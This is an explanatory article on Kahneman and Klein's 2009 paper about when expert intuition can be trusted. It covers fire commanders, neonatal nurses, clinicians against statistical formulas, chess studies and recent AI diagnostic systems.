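# Kahneman and Klein's 2009 paper on when to trust expert intuition

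## The case for expert intuition and the case against it

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, is an article in *American Psychologist* about when to trust a professional's intuition. The two psychologists reviewed the studies on which each had built a career and ran no new experiment. They concluded that whether to trust an intuition depends on how regular the professional's working environment is and whether the professional has had a chance to learn its regularities.

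Kahneman and Klein came to the question of expert intuition from opposing research traditions. Kahneman (1934–2024) was a Princeton psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics. He and Amos Tversky founded the heuristics and biases tradition, which studies mental shortcuts and the systematic errors they produce. Klein, who left an Air Force laboratory in 1978 to start a research company, led the naturalistic decision making tradition, which studies how experienced people decide in real working conditions.

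An intuitive judgment comes to mind quickly and without effort, often for reasons the person cannot state. Psychologists commonly assign such judgments to System 1, which covers mental operations that are automatic, involuntary and nearly effortless. System 2 covers deliberate operations, such as multiplying 17 by 24 or checking whether a first impression makes sense. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, typically one that answers an easy question in place of a hard one. For example, suppose people are told that Julie, who is about to graduate, could read fluently at four, and are asked to guess her grade average. Most think at once of an average about as impressive as her early reading. Early reading is only loosely tied to later grades, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the typical student's average. This error is a bias because it runs in the same direction each time, unlike random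 scatter in a person's judgments, which is a separate fault.

### Chess masters, fire commanders and nurses

Klein's tradition grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best move at all. Building on this work in 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon treated the master's skill as a kind of perception. They estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, and strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn them. Recognising a pattern brings a good move to mind, so the master can skip most of the calculation. Simon therefore defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory.

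In 1984, it was an open question whether anything similar happens when lives are at stake. That year the Army Research Institute invited proposals on how people make life-and-death decisions under time pressure. Klein (2011) recalls in *Insight* that the literature at the time implied nobody could decide well in under half an hour, yet some people plainly did. Klein went to ask firefighters. In a practice interview, an officer with 16 years in the service told him that he could not remember ever making a decision, since he just followed procedures. When Klein asked to see the manual, the officer said that there wasn't one and that "you just know."

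The full study is *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), by Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, who had published a first version in 1986. They interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult or unusual incident, and the interviewers then went back through it on a timeline, looking for decision points, where the commander could have done something else. They counted 156 in 32 incidents. The researchers had expected commanders who were short of time to compare only two options. They thought this was a radical guess, but the commanders usually didn't compare options at all. At 127 of the decision points, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation (or, in three cases, a likeness to one particular past event) and took the action associated with it. At 18 the commander weighed several options, and at 11 the commander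 had to invent one. Nearly four-fifths of the decisions took less than a minute.

Eight of the 18 deliberated decisions came from a single midwinter fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for a week and was unlike any the local crews had fought. They floundered for two days, stopped on the third to plan, and eventually brought in consultants who had seen such fires before. Commanders who had no pattern to match debated their options instead, which was roughly what textbooks of the time recommended for all decisions.

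These counts call for some caution because the officers were recalling events, a few of them more than five years old. Some moments counted as decisions only because the interviewers suggested an alternative that the officer had never considered. The team also did not formally check whether two coders would classify a given decision the same way. Klein and colleagues said the interviews were a source of hypotheses, not firm evidence for the model they drew from them. They studied how commanders decide and did not measure how good the decisions were.

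The model in question is the recognition-primed decision model. Klein explains it in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), a volume that Klein, Orasanu and colleagues edited, with the help of a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander arrives after a report of fire in the basement and sees no smoke at the front. He goes round the side, finds flames climbing the laundry chute, and recognises a vertical-shaft fire that has only just started. Recognition of this kind supplies four things together:

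- a goal within reach (put the fire out before it spreads);
- the cues that matter, a cue being any feature of the situation that helps to tell what is going on (here, how far up the shaft the fire has climbed);
- an expectation (the crews can get above it in time);
- a typical action (send hoses to the first and second floors).

He gives the order. A commander with doubts and a little time would first imagine how the action would play out, which Klein calls mental simulation, and then carry it out, change it, or drop it for the next most typical one.

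The commander's expectation was wrong. The crews reported that the fire had already climbed past them, and from the front of the building he now saw smoke coming from under the eaves. He pictured how the fire must have spread, with flames going up the chute to the fourth floor and then pushing smoke along the corridor. He now saw it as a different type of fire, and his goal became getting people out. The front stairway, which had been irrelevant until then, became the escape route to protect. He expected that there might not be time to empty the building, so he stopped the attack on the fire, ordered a search and called a second alarm. He made these decisions without ever comparing two plans, and the crews brought out about twenty people.

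This example is a slightly odd choice to illustrate expert intuition, because the expert's first reading was wrong, which the researchers attributed to an incomplete inspection. But it does show how the model allows for error. A commander who recognises a pattern uses it to make predictions, and if one fails, the commander has a reason to look again.

Mental simulation played a larger part in another of the study's incidents. A semi-conscious woman lay face down across the metal struts of a highway sign, high above the road. The officer considered the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front, but rejected it after imagining his crew turning her over. He rejected a second kind of strap for the same reason. He then thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder, because it would buckle from behind. All this took less than a minute. But the belt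 was designed for a sturdy person in a fire coat, and the woman slid through it. Luckily, a crew had raised a ladder from the road below, and they caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that a rope around her wrists would have worked.

Simon called taking the first option that looks good enough "satisficing." It is fast, but the expert may never consider a better option. The rescue also shows that Klein's expert does not act on impulse alone. The expert thought of the ladder belt through System 1 and then used System 2 to imagine using it, but neither process revealed that the belt was too large for the woman.

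The most striking evidence on Klein's side comes from Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter's study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses could not explain how they knew. The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a form of interview that asks what the person noticed at each moment of specific incidents, rather than for a general theory of the skill. According to Kahneman and Klein, the interviews revealed a range of cues and patterns, some of them new to the medical and nursing literature, and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, and a training programme for new nurses followed. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the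 same approach for necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that endangers newborns, and again drew out knowledge that nursing textbooks of the time lacked.

So the nurses' feeling was based on real signs of the infants' condition, which other people could learn to recognize. This is stronger evidence than the firefighters' stories because a blood test is an independent check. Interviews about remembered incidents are still better for explaining successful judgments than for counting false alarms.

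Klein's field, naturalistic decision making, does more than praise experts. It took shape after the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with some of the most advanced technology in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988. The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. The field grew out of a 1989 meeting in Dayton, Ohio, where about thirty researchers who worked with firefighters, officers, nuclear plant controllers and others looked for what their findings had in common.

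### Officer cadets, clinicians and formulas

Kahneman's first experience of professional intuition was of his own, which proved unreliable. In the 1950s, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he helped assess candidates for officer training. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) describes a test in which eight strangers, wearing numbered tags in place of their insignia, had to haul a long log to a wall while the assessors watched. After such sessions and the interviews, he felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how the candidate would do in training and in combat. Figures from the officer school later showed that the forecasts were hardly better than guesses. He was most struck that his confidence was undiminished when the next batch of candidates arrived. He named this the illusion of validity, meaning confidence in a judgment that its accuracy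 does not justify.

In 1955, while still in the army, Kahneman read a book by the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl that made sense of the experience. Kahneman (2019) later called Meehl a lifelong hero. The book, published in 1954, reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, most of them clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from success in school to relapse and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every comparison. Meehl blamed this partly on systematic errors, above all the neglect of base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in general. Clinicians absorbed in the details of one patient tended to forget them.

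A second reason is that people are inconsistent. A clinician who sees the same file twice may judge it differently the second time. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. He used ratings that Meehl had gathered from 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. They saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. For each clinician, Goldberg built a model by computing the set of 11 weights that best reproduced that clinician's ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to build the models. He then compared the clinicians and their models against those diagnoses, and 86 per cent of the models were more accurate than the clinician they were based on. When he built the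 models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, the figure was 72 per cent.

It is strange that a copy should outdo the original. Goldberg's explanation rests on an equation that divides a judge's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy of judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Accuracy here is the correlation with the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the test scales. G is how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with the best one, and Rₛ is how consistently the judge follows the judge's own weighted sum. C stands for valid insight that no weighted sum can express. The model's accuracy is G × Rₑ.

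For the typical clinician, G was .68, Rₑ .46, Rₛ .77 and C .08. The model scores about .31. The clinician loses about .07 by departing from the rule and recovers about .05 through insights that the rule leaves out; the average clinician's actual score was .28. The clinicians had good reason to expect to gain more than they lost, because users of the test traditionally believed that psychosis shows in complicated patterns across the scales, which a weighted sum would miss.

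The margin averaged only a few hundredths, and the result is better evidence that the clinicians were inconsistent than that the models were good. Another comparison supports this reading. When Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient, accuracy rose to .35, and a model of this average did no better than the average itself. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random scatter that a model would remove.

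Kahneman's research with Tversky began in 1969 with a study of experts. They asked sophisticated researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases a psychological experiment would need in various realistic situations. The researchers knew the rules for working this out but didn't apply them, and their answers were wrong. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to calculate the number instead of trusting their intuition. Researchers in their tradition have since tended to compare experts' judgments with calculations.

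### Two yardsticks for an expert

The two traditions disagree partly because they define expertise differently. Researchers in Klein's field usually have no scores to use. A fire captain has no win–loss record like a chess player's, so they rely on the judgment of colleagues, provided that the colleagues agree and there is some evidence that their consensus reflects real success. If others in the service say that a fire would not have spread as far with X in command instead of Y, then X is an expert, and the best practitioners set the standard for the rest. Researchers in Kahneman's field compare professionals with the best possible use of the available information, which usually means a statistical formula tested on new cases. Kahneman and Klein call this criterion significantly more demanding. Klein could not have applied it in his study of firefighters because he had no formula to compare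 with the captains.

Goldberg's clinicians can be held to both standards, because he scored them against each other and against the arithmetic.

| Source of the judgment | Correlation with actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum of the 11 scales | .46 |
| Simple formula (add three scales, subtract two) | .44 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | .35 |
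| Typical clinician | .28 |
| Least accurate clinician | .14 |

The clinician who scored .39 was the best of 29 professionals and far ahead of the typical one. A researcher from Klein's tradition would reasonably want to ask this person which features of a profile he or she noticed. Yet a sum that a clerk could do on paper was more accurate than the same clinician. The two findings are compatible because a person can outperform other professionals and still fail to use some of the information in the test scores.

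The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and in three of the seven samples the most accurate clinician beat the formula. But the top clinician changed from sample to sample, and picking the best of 29 after seeing the results overstates that clinician's skill. Goldberg also saw no obvious way to find the best judge where the true diagnoses are unknown, which is where a profession would have to rely on reputation. Agreement with the group was a poor guide to who was best. Models of the clinicians closest to the consensus did about as well as the consensus, while models of those who departed from it did either much better or much worse.

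## The conditions on which they agreed

Reputation is a poor guide to skill where nobody can check the answers, so Kahneman and Klein asked how a person could have acquired the skill. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation calls up information stored in the expert's memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this account, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill but cannot explain why is doing the same kind of thing as a small child who can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain the difference.

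Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition, which depends on recognising cues. The environment must offer cues that indicate what is going on, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. If either condition is missing, a correct intuition is luck. Even when both are met, talent matters, and many dedicated chess players never become grandmasters.

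Kahneman later spoke of three conditions, because he counted practice and feedback separately. The substance is the same, and the 2009 paper mentions predictability, experience and feedback as three factors at one point. Wilson and Kiely (2023), in *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, keep two conditions and put exposure and feedback together under learning. One reason to separate them is that people can get a lot of practice with very little feedback. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of hiring managers, who see how the people they hired turn out but rarely learn how the rejected candidates would have done. Even after twenty years of interviews, they may not know whether the signs of promise they look for predict good performance.

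### Valid but uncertain

Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid if it has stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. The cues need only be identifiable in principle. The neonatal nurses relied on valid cues before any researcher had written them down.

An environment can be highly valid and still highly uncertain, and Kahneman and Klein class poker and warfare as both. A poker player can bet correctly and lose the hand, but a player who has learned to spot favourable bets will do better over many hands.

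Kahneman and Klein's main contrast is between firefighting and the stock market. A building that is about to collapse very likely gives some early sign, which an experienced commander could learn to notice. Public information is unlikely to show which share is about to rise, because investors would already have acted on it and moved the price. So they would trust the commander's feeling about the building over the trader's feeling about the share.

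Larrick and Feiler add that the same person, with the same knowledge, can face both valid and invalid tasks. Valuing a company is a fairly predictable task, since earnings, growth and competition all bear on it, but predicting how its share price will change from its present level is close to impossible. Similarly, sports experts can estimate the margin by which one football team should beat another, but they can't reliably say which team will do better than that estimate.

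An environment can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such environments wicked. His best example, borrowed from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. He had practice, clear feedback and an impressive record, but his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

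Larrick and Feiler use "wicked" more broadly, to include feedback that is delayed, ambiguous or incomplete. For example, a shopkeeper can count unsold stock to see how far an order exceeded demand, but after selling out knows only that demand was higher than the order, not by how much. In experiments with this kind of feedback, people came to underestimate demand, even when they had been trained in stock management principles and were paid for accuracy.

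### Why low predictability limits skill

Kahneman and Klein print no formula, but the lens model equation that Goldberg used for his clinicians makes their argument easier to follow. In the simplest case, the judge has no valid insight beyond a weighted sum of the cues, and the equation shrinks to a product:

accuracy of judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

The three terms are, in order, how closely the judge's weights match the best ones, how predictable the outcome is, and how consistent the judge is. Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's river level from rainfall and upstream gauges, and then predicts the sales of first novels from their genre and the publisher's advance. The numbers are invented, and the forecaster handles the cues equally well in both tasks.

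| | River level | Sales of first novels |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability (Rₑ) | .90 | .30 |
| Match of weights (G) | .90 | .90 |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | .80 | .80 |
| Forecaster's accuracy | .65 | .22 |
| Accuracy of the forecaster's own rule, applied with perfect consistency | .81 | .27 |
| Accuracy with perfect weights and perfect consistency | .90 | .30 |

A flawless judge of first novels would score .30, less than half the imperfect forecaster's score in the river task. More practice with these cues cannot raise that maximum. Replacing the forecaster with a perfectly consistent model, as Goldberg did with his clinicians, raises accuracy by a quarter in both tasks.

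Real judges may exceed the ceiling if they notice something that the listed cues omit, which matters for experts. The term C in the full equation represents this contribution.

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) pooled about five decades of lens model studies, covering 259 judgment tasks. The version published in *Psychological Bulletin* (2008) covers 249 tasks and reaches the same broad conclusions. In the 2007 figures, the judges' accuracy averaged .55, and models of the judges would have averaged .64. The tasks were mostly rather predictable, with an average Rₑ of .79, so the judges had considerable room for skill, but inconsistency lowered their accuracy.

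Replacing novices with weighted-sum models of their own judgments would have added .11 to their accuracy on average, but doing the same for experts would have added only .01. Experts' judgments contained more valid information that the models missed than novices' judgments did, and this made up for nearly all the accuracy the experts lost by being inconsistent. Overall, the experts were no more accurate than the novices. This comparison is rough, though, because the experts had generally faced less predictable tasks and only 27 of the 259 tasks involved experts.

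In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) restricted a similar analysis to 52 tasks that resembled real decisions and gave no feedback. The models' average advantage was .12 over novices and .03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero, but they found no clear evidence that expertise explained the difference. In four tasks that involved forecasting temperature and rainfall, the models had no advantage over the forecasters. The models' overall advantage was considerably larger when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar faults in a slightly smaller set of studies.

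Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome after each judgment helped them to learn, which raises a doubt about the agreed conditions. Information about the task itself, such as how much weight each cue deserves, did help. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory exercises of about a hundred trials, often with artificial cues, whereas a nurse has years to learn. Still, it makes sense that people learn slowly from outcomes alone in an uncertain task, where a bad result often follows a good judgment. The training programme for neonatal nurses told them which signs to look for, so they did not have to learn from outcomes alone.

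Explaining experts' failures by the low validity of their environment also risks circularity. Kahneman and Klein admit that validity isn't always easy to determine, and they inferred that long-range political forecasting was impossible partly because experts consistently failed at it. Low validity can't explain the experts' failure if that failure is the evidence for it. Testing a formula on new cases partly solves this problem. If the formula predicts the outcome, the environment must be at least that valid, however poorly the experts do. If the formula and the experts both fail, there may still be useful cues that nobody has found.

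### Skill in one task and not in the next

Kahneman and Klein did not claim to have discovered these conditions. In 1992, James Shanteau had reviewed research on many professions and sorted them by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Shanteau found several features of the work that separated the two groups, including how predictable the outcomes were, how much experience people had and how good their feedback was. He also found that people performed better when they judged something stable, such as soil or grain, than something that kept changing, such as a fire.

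Shanteau looked for the features after sorting the professions, so his review is better for suggesting the conditions than for testing them. Its most useful result may be that nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging "hard" figures such as accounts receivable (the money customers owe a company) but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

Kahneman and Klein believe that professionals usually have real skill in some of their tasks but little or none in others, which they call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Physicians are expert in some diagnoses and occasionally meet a case entirely new to them.

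The two men had different cases in mind. Klein thought of experts who do their usual job and run into an unusual situation, such as a fire crew in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding. For him, noticing that a case fits no familiar pattern is itself a mark of expertise. Kahneman thought of people who apply knowledge that works well in one task to a different task. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects skilfully and then feel equally able to judge whether its shares are underpriced. The mistake is hard for both the analyst and the client to see because the analyst does know the company well.

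### Why feeling sure is not enough

Kahneman and Klein concluded that experts generally cannot sense where their skill ends, and used a puzzle studied by the psychologist Shane Frederick to show why. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball. The bat is $1 more expensive than the ball, and the puzzle is to work out the ball's price. Almost everyone thinks at once of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered wrongly, as did up to 90 per cent at less selective universities.

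The wrong answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem comes to mind as quickly and easily as a good move comes to a chess master. People can't tell from the experience alone whether an intuition comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. Their confidence depends largely on whether the information is consistent, and weak evidence can be very consistent, especially when several pieces of it repeat each other. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise asking about the environment and the person's history of learning it, rather than how confident the person feels.

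This advice is sound for an outsider who doesn't know the judge's record, but confidence is informative in some fields. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which it rained 90 per cent of the time when meteorologists had put the chance at 90 per cent. In other studies, people who say they are 90 per cent sure are typically right about 70 per cent of the time. Meteorologists forecast every day and find out within a day whether it rained, so they can learn how far to trust their forecasts as well as how to make them. Klein had similarly noticed that the weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists he knew typically refused to give opinions outside their own area.

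### How much practice a fire commander gets

Kahneman and Klein count firefighting among the fairly valid environments, but commanders also need enough practice. In *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*, Krasuski (2015), who works at Warsaw's fire service college, doubts that they get it. Krasuski reports that the city's most experienced commander had 1,256 hours of command over a whole career, or about 31 forty-hour weeks, with feedback of middling quality. Krasuski takes this as one reason to develop computer systems that would advise the commander or even take over.

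The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because Krasuski wrongly says that Kahneman and Klein require tens of thousands of hours. They mention 10,000 hours as an estimate for chess masters, and add that people can acquire most skills with less. A child doesn't need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. Even in chess, according to Larrick and Feiler, some players have become grandmasters after 3,000 hours. The Warsaw figure also covers only time in command, and an officer can learn a lot about fire while someone else gives the orders.

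Kahneman and Klein also suggest that fire commanders learn from fires they have only imagined or discussed with colleagues. This is plausible, since pilots learn from simulators and doctors from written accounts of rare diseases. But an imagined fire goes however the commander imagines it, without the feedback a simulator gives. How much commanders learn this way depends on whether someone in the conversation knows how such a fire behaves.

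Krasuski's remark about feedback seems the more serious one. A commander sees whether the fire went out, but not whether a different order would have saved another floor. No one in this exchange measured how many fires it takes to become a good commander. It is reasonable to believe that commanders get enough practice with ordinary house fires, but doubtful that they get enough with rare kinds of fire.

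### First moves and second thoughts in chess

Another objection is that recognition is only part of expertise, and that experts are also better at deliberate analysis. Chess is the best field for testing this, because ratings measure players' skill and computers can score their judgments.

Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, tested 63 strong players, including eight of the 39 players in the world then rated above 2700. Each player saw 56 positions for five seconds each and judged who stood better, on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. A chess program supplied the correct answers. Differences in rating accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the players' errors, so stronger players see more at a glance. Everyone did worse when there were more pieces on the board. This fits Simon's idea that players understand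 a position by combining smaller familiar patterns, which takes longer when there are more patterns to combine.

Judging positions by intuition in five seconds, the world-class players were off by 1.17 steps on average and the candidate masters, the weakest group, by 1.58. The candidate masters did only slightly better than a player who answered "equal" every time, who would have been off by 1.71 because the positions were spread evenly over the seven steps.

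More time to think helps chess players. Chassy and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Moxley and colleagues compared the first move that players mentioned with the move they chose after up to five minutes' thought. Stronger players already had better first moves, but in complex positions players at every level improved on their first idea, and the final choice was more closely related to skill than the first. Other research points to the value of fast recognition. In 1988, Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Beth Crandall found that masters kept up the quality of their moves when they had about five seconds for each instead of about two minutes, while weaker players did not. But a later study found that stronger players searched further ahead even in speed chess, so fast play does not rule out calculation.

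The type of problem also matters. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) compared chess players' fast choices with their considered ones. It found that less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions, where the consequences are immediate, than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports two laboratory studies, one on basketball and one on telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well.

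Chassy and colleagues conclude that recognition and search alternate throughout a player's thinking, and they reject the view that a fast system runs first and a slow one follows only if needed. This is a problem for a strict division into System 1 and System 2, but less of one for the agreed conditions, which concern only whether an expert's first idea is likely to be good. When they had time, Klein's commanders also tested their ideas by imagining the result. The evidence from chess suggests that an expert who has a few extra minutes in a difficult position should use them.

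## Where they still differed, and what later evidence shows

### Unusual problems

Kahneman and Klein disagreed about what an expert with a few minutes to spare should do with a first impression when the problem is unlike any the expert has met before. They explained why in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, a management journal.

On intuition in general, each man expressed views somewhat similar to the other's. Klein said that nobody should ever trust a gut feeling, if that means acting on it without further thought. He would treat it as one piece of information and look for reasons it might be wrong. Kahneman said that people who are short of time have to follow their intuitions.

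Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about whether executives should listen to their intuitions in decisions such as whether to enter a new market or buy another company. Klein did not think these decisions had high validity, but he thought they had enough structure for executives to do so. Kahneman was wary of intuition unless the expert had dealt with many similar cases, as a surgeon has with a common operation. He worried most about what executives fail to consider. For example, they may feel certain that a product has promise without asking whether a rival is already ahead with the same idea.

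Kahneman has the better case here, judging by the conditions the two men had agreed on. Moderate validity means there is something to learn, but someone who buys four companies in a career, and waits years to see how each purchase turns out, has little chance to learn it. Klein's own fire study also supports this view, since the crews at the burning oil pumping station floundered until they stopped to plan. An executive's reputation is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition can be trusted. Both men thought people who reach the top are good at inspiring confidence even when they have no strong basis for their judgments, and Kahneman added that companies tend to promote lucky risk-takers.

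Klein's best argument is that first impressions tell people which information is relevant, and that without them people are overwhelmed by information. He also thought that techniques for avoiding errors can get in the way of insights. Kahneman would postpone intuition for as long as possible, because an early guess distorts later judgments. If a team discussing an acquisition mentions a price too soon, it will give that number more weight than it deserves.

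Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and the evidence for it is strong. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, their answers can differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two figures. The high figure makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, and the low one makes them think of Volkswagens. People confidently deny that the figure influenced them. Researchers have found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property sales as well as in laboratories.

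The two men's advice is easier to combine than they suggested. A team can use its experience to decide what to investigate about a company and still wait to name a price until it has the answers. Their advice conflicts when the first impression is itself a conclusion, such as a feeling that the company is badly run. Researchers could test this with files from past acquisitions with known results. They would ask a random half of a group of experienced buyers for a judgment at the start and the rest only at the end, then compare the groups' errors and the problems each group noticed.

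### When algorithms beat people

In this debate, an algorithm is any fixed rule or statistical formula that turns information about a case into a prediction or decision. By 2000, William Grove and colleagues had pooled 136 comparisons between algorithms and human judges, far more than Meehl had. Most came from clinical psychology and medicine. The team left out studies of non-human outcomes, such as weather and horse races.

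| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| No difference | 65 | 48% |
| Clinician more accurate | 8 | 6% |

Both traditions can find support in these figures. Clinicians did at least as well as the algorithm in more than half of the studies. But in the studies where one did better, it was the algorithm about eight times out of nine, and a tie is also a reason to use the algorithm if it is cheaper.

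Kahneman and Klein argued that clinicians' poorer performance against algorithms does not show that they are inept. They knew of no study comparing the two in which clinicians had missed a highly valid cue that the algorithm used. People usually learn to find such cues, but they often miss weak ones or use them inconsistently.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that algorithms clearly outperform people when validity is either very low or very high. Lending is their example of low validity. Few borrowers default, and the signs that one will are faint, but a formula can detect faint signs and use them consistently. When validity is very high, people know what to do but their attention sometimes lapses. To use invented numbers, if the driver of an airport train stopped correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and an automatic system did so 99.999 per cent of the time, the driver would make 100 mistakes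 in 100,000 stops and the system would make one. This implies that skilled people should do about as well as algorithms between these extremes.

Klein's colleagues had long stressed how much it takes to build a useful algorithm, and Kahneman agreed that it requires:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate;
- a reliable way to measure the outcome;
- a body of similar cases;
- benefits that justify the cost;
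- conditions that are unlikely to change and make the algorithm obsolete.

Kahneman and Klein also both wanted people to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment. Supervision is hard because people become passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

Medicine is a good test of their claim because they called it a field of fairly high validity, where doctors should be hard for algorithms to beat. Some of Grove's results already fitted this poorly, since algorithms had some of their largest advantages on throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders. Recent results from artificial intelligence fit it even less well.

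The most striking evidence comes from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which announced a study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Older medical AI systems typically examine all of a patient's information at once. MAI-DxO instead uses each answer to decide what to ask or test next, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains.

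Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what is asked for. If a requested test is not in the file, the model makes up a plausible result. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors, who rank the possible diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, monitor the cost and check the work.

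Microsoft also tried the system on a second set of cases, from emergency departments.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very difficult journal cases | 83% | 22% without reference materials, 36% with them |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These margins are very large for a field in which doctors should be able to compete with algorithms. The journal cases are fairly simple to explain because they are valid but rare. The right questions and tests usually lead to the answer, but a family doctor may never have seen the disease and so lack the opportunity to learn, which was the second agreed condition. A language model has learned from far more medical writing than anyone could read, and Nori and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of these cases. So an algorithm can also outperform people in a fairly valid environment if it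 has had much more opportunity to learn than any person, which Kahneman and Klein's rule does not allow for.

Rarity does less to explain the emergency cases, where a different study found a narrower gap. An OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases, against 55 per cent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

The comparison also favours MAI-DxO in some ways. The 21 doctors in the earlier version were all generalists, who might have referred such patients to a specialist. All the journal patients were ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that a simulation cannot establish what happens to patients. Microsoft is following the simulation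 with a hospital study.

Other research has found a weakness in language models that critics of human intuition would recognise. Arya Rao and colleagues found that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities beforehand, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). M3 Global Research adds that the models could settle on one diagnosis too early when several were still plausible.

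Even so, language models weaken the argument that algorithms are too hard to build. MAI-DxO chooses its own questions instead of working from a fixed list of variables, and nobody had to collect similar cases for each disease. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents a case. They still needed a reliable outcome to score it against, which the published diagnoses supplied. A hospital would often have no such answer to check against, which makes supervision more important and more difficult.

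### Checklists and premortems

Unlike algorithms, checklists leave the judgment to the expert. Kahneman liked them, but Klein mostly did not. In the McKinsey interview, Klein was happy for pilots to use them before take-off, because the task is repetitive and the environment is highly valid, but he was less keen on them in ambiguous situations. A checklist gives instructions of the form "if this, then that," and he thought it takes expertise to tell whether the "if" applies. Kahneman answered that people need checklists most where validity is low. A checklist cannot prevent every error there, but it may stop people from being overconfident.

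Klein seems to have had in mind lists of what to do, and Kahneman lists for checking how a group reached its decision. Kahneman would ask where each number came from, whether the leader's opinion had swayed the others, and whether several sources were really one source repeated. He explained the last two questions with a jar of coins. When people guess the number of coins separately, the average becomes more accurate as more people guess, but if they hear one another's guesses, the first guess influences the rest and they share its error. He therefore suggested that people write down their conclusions before discussing them in a meeting.

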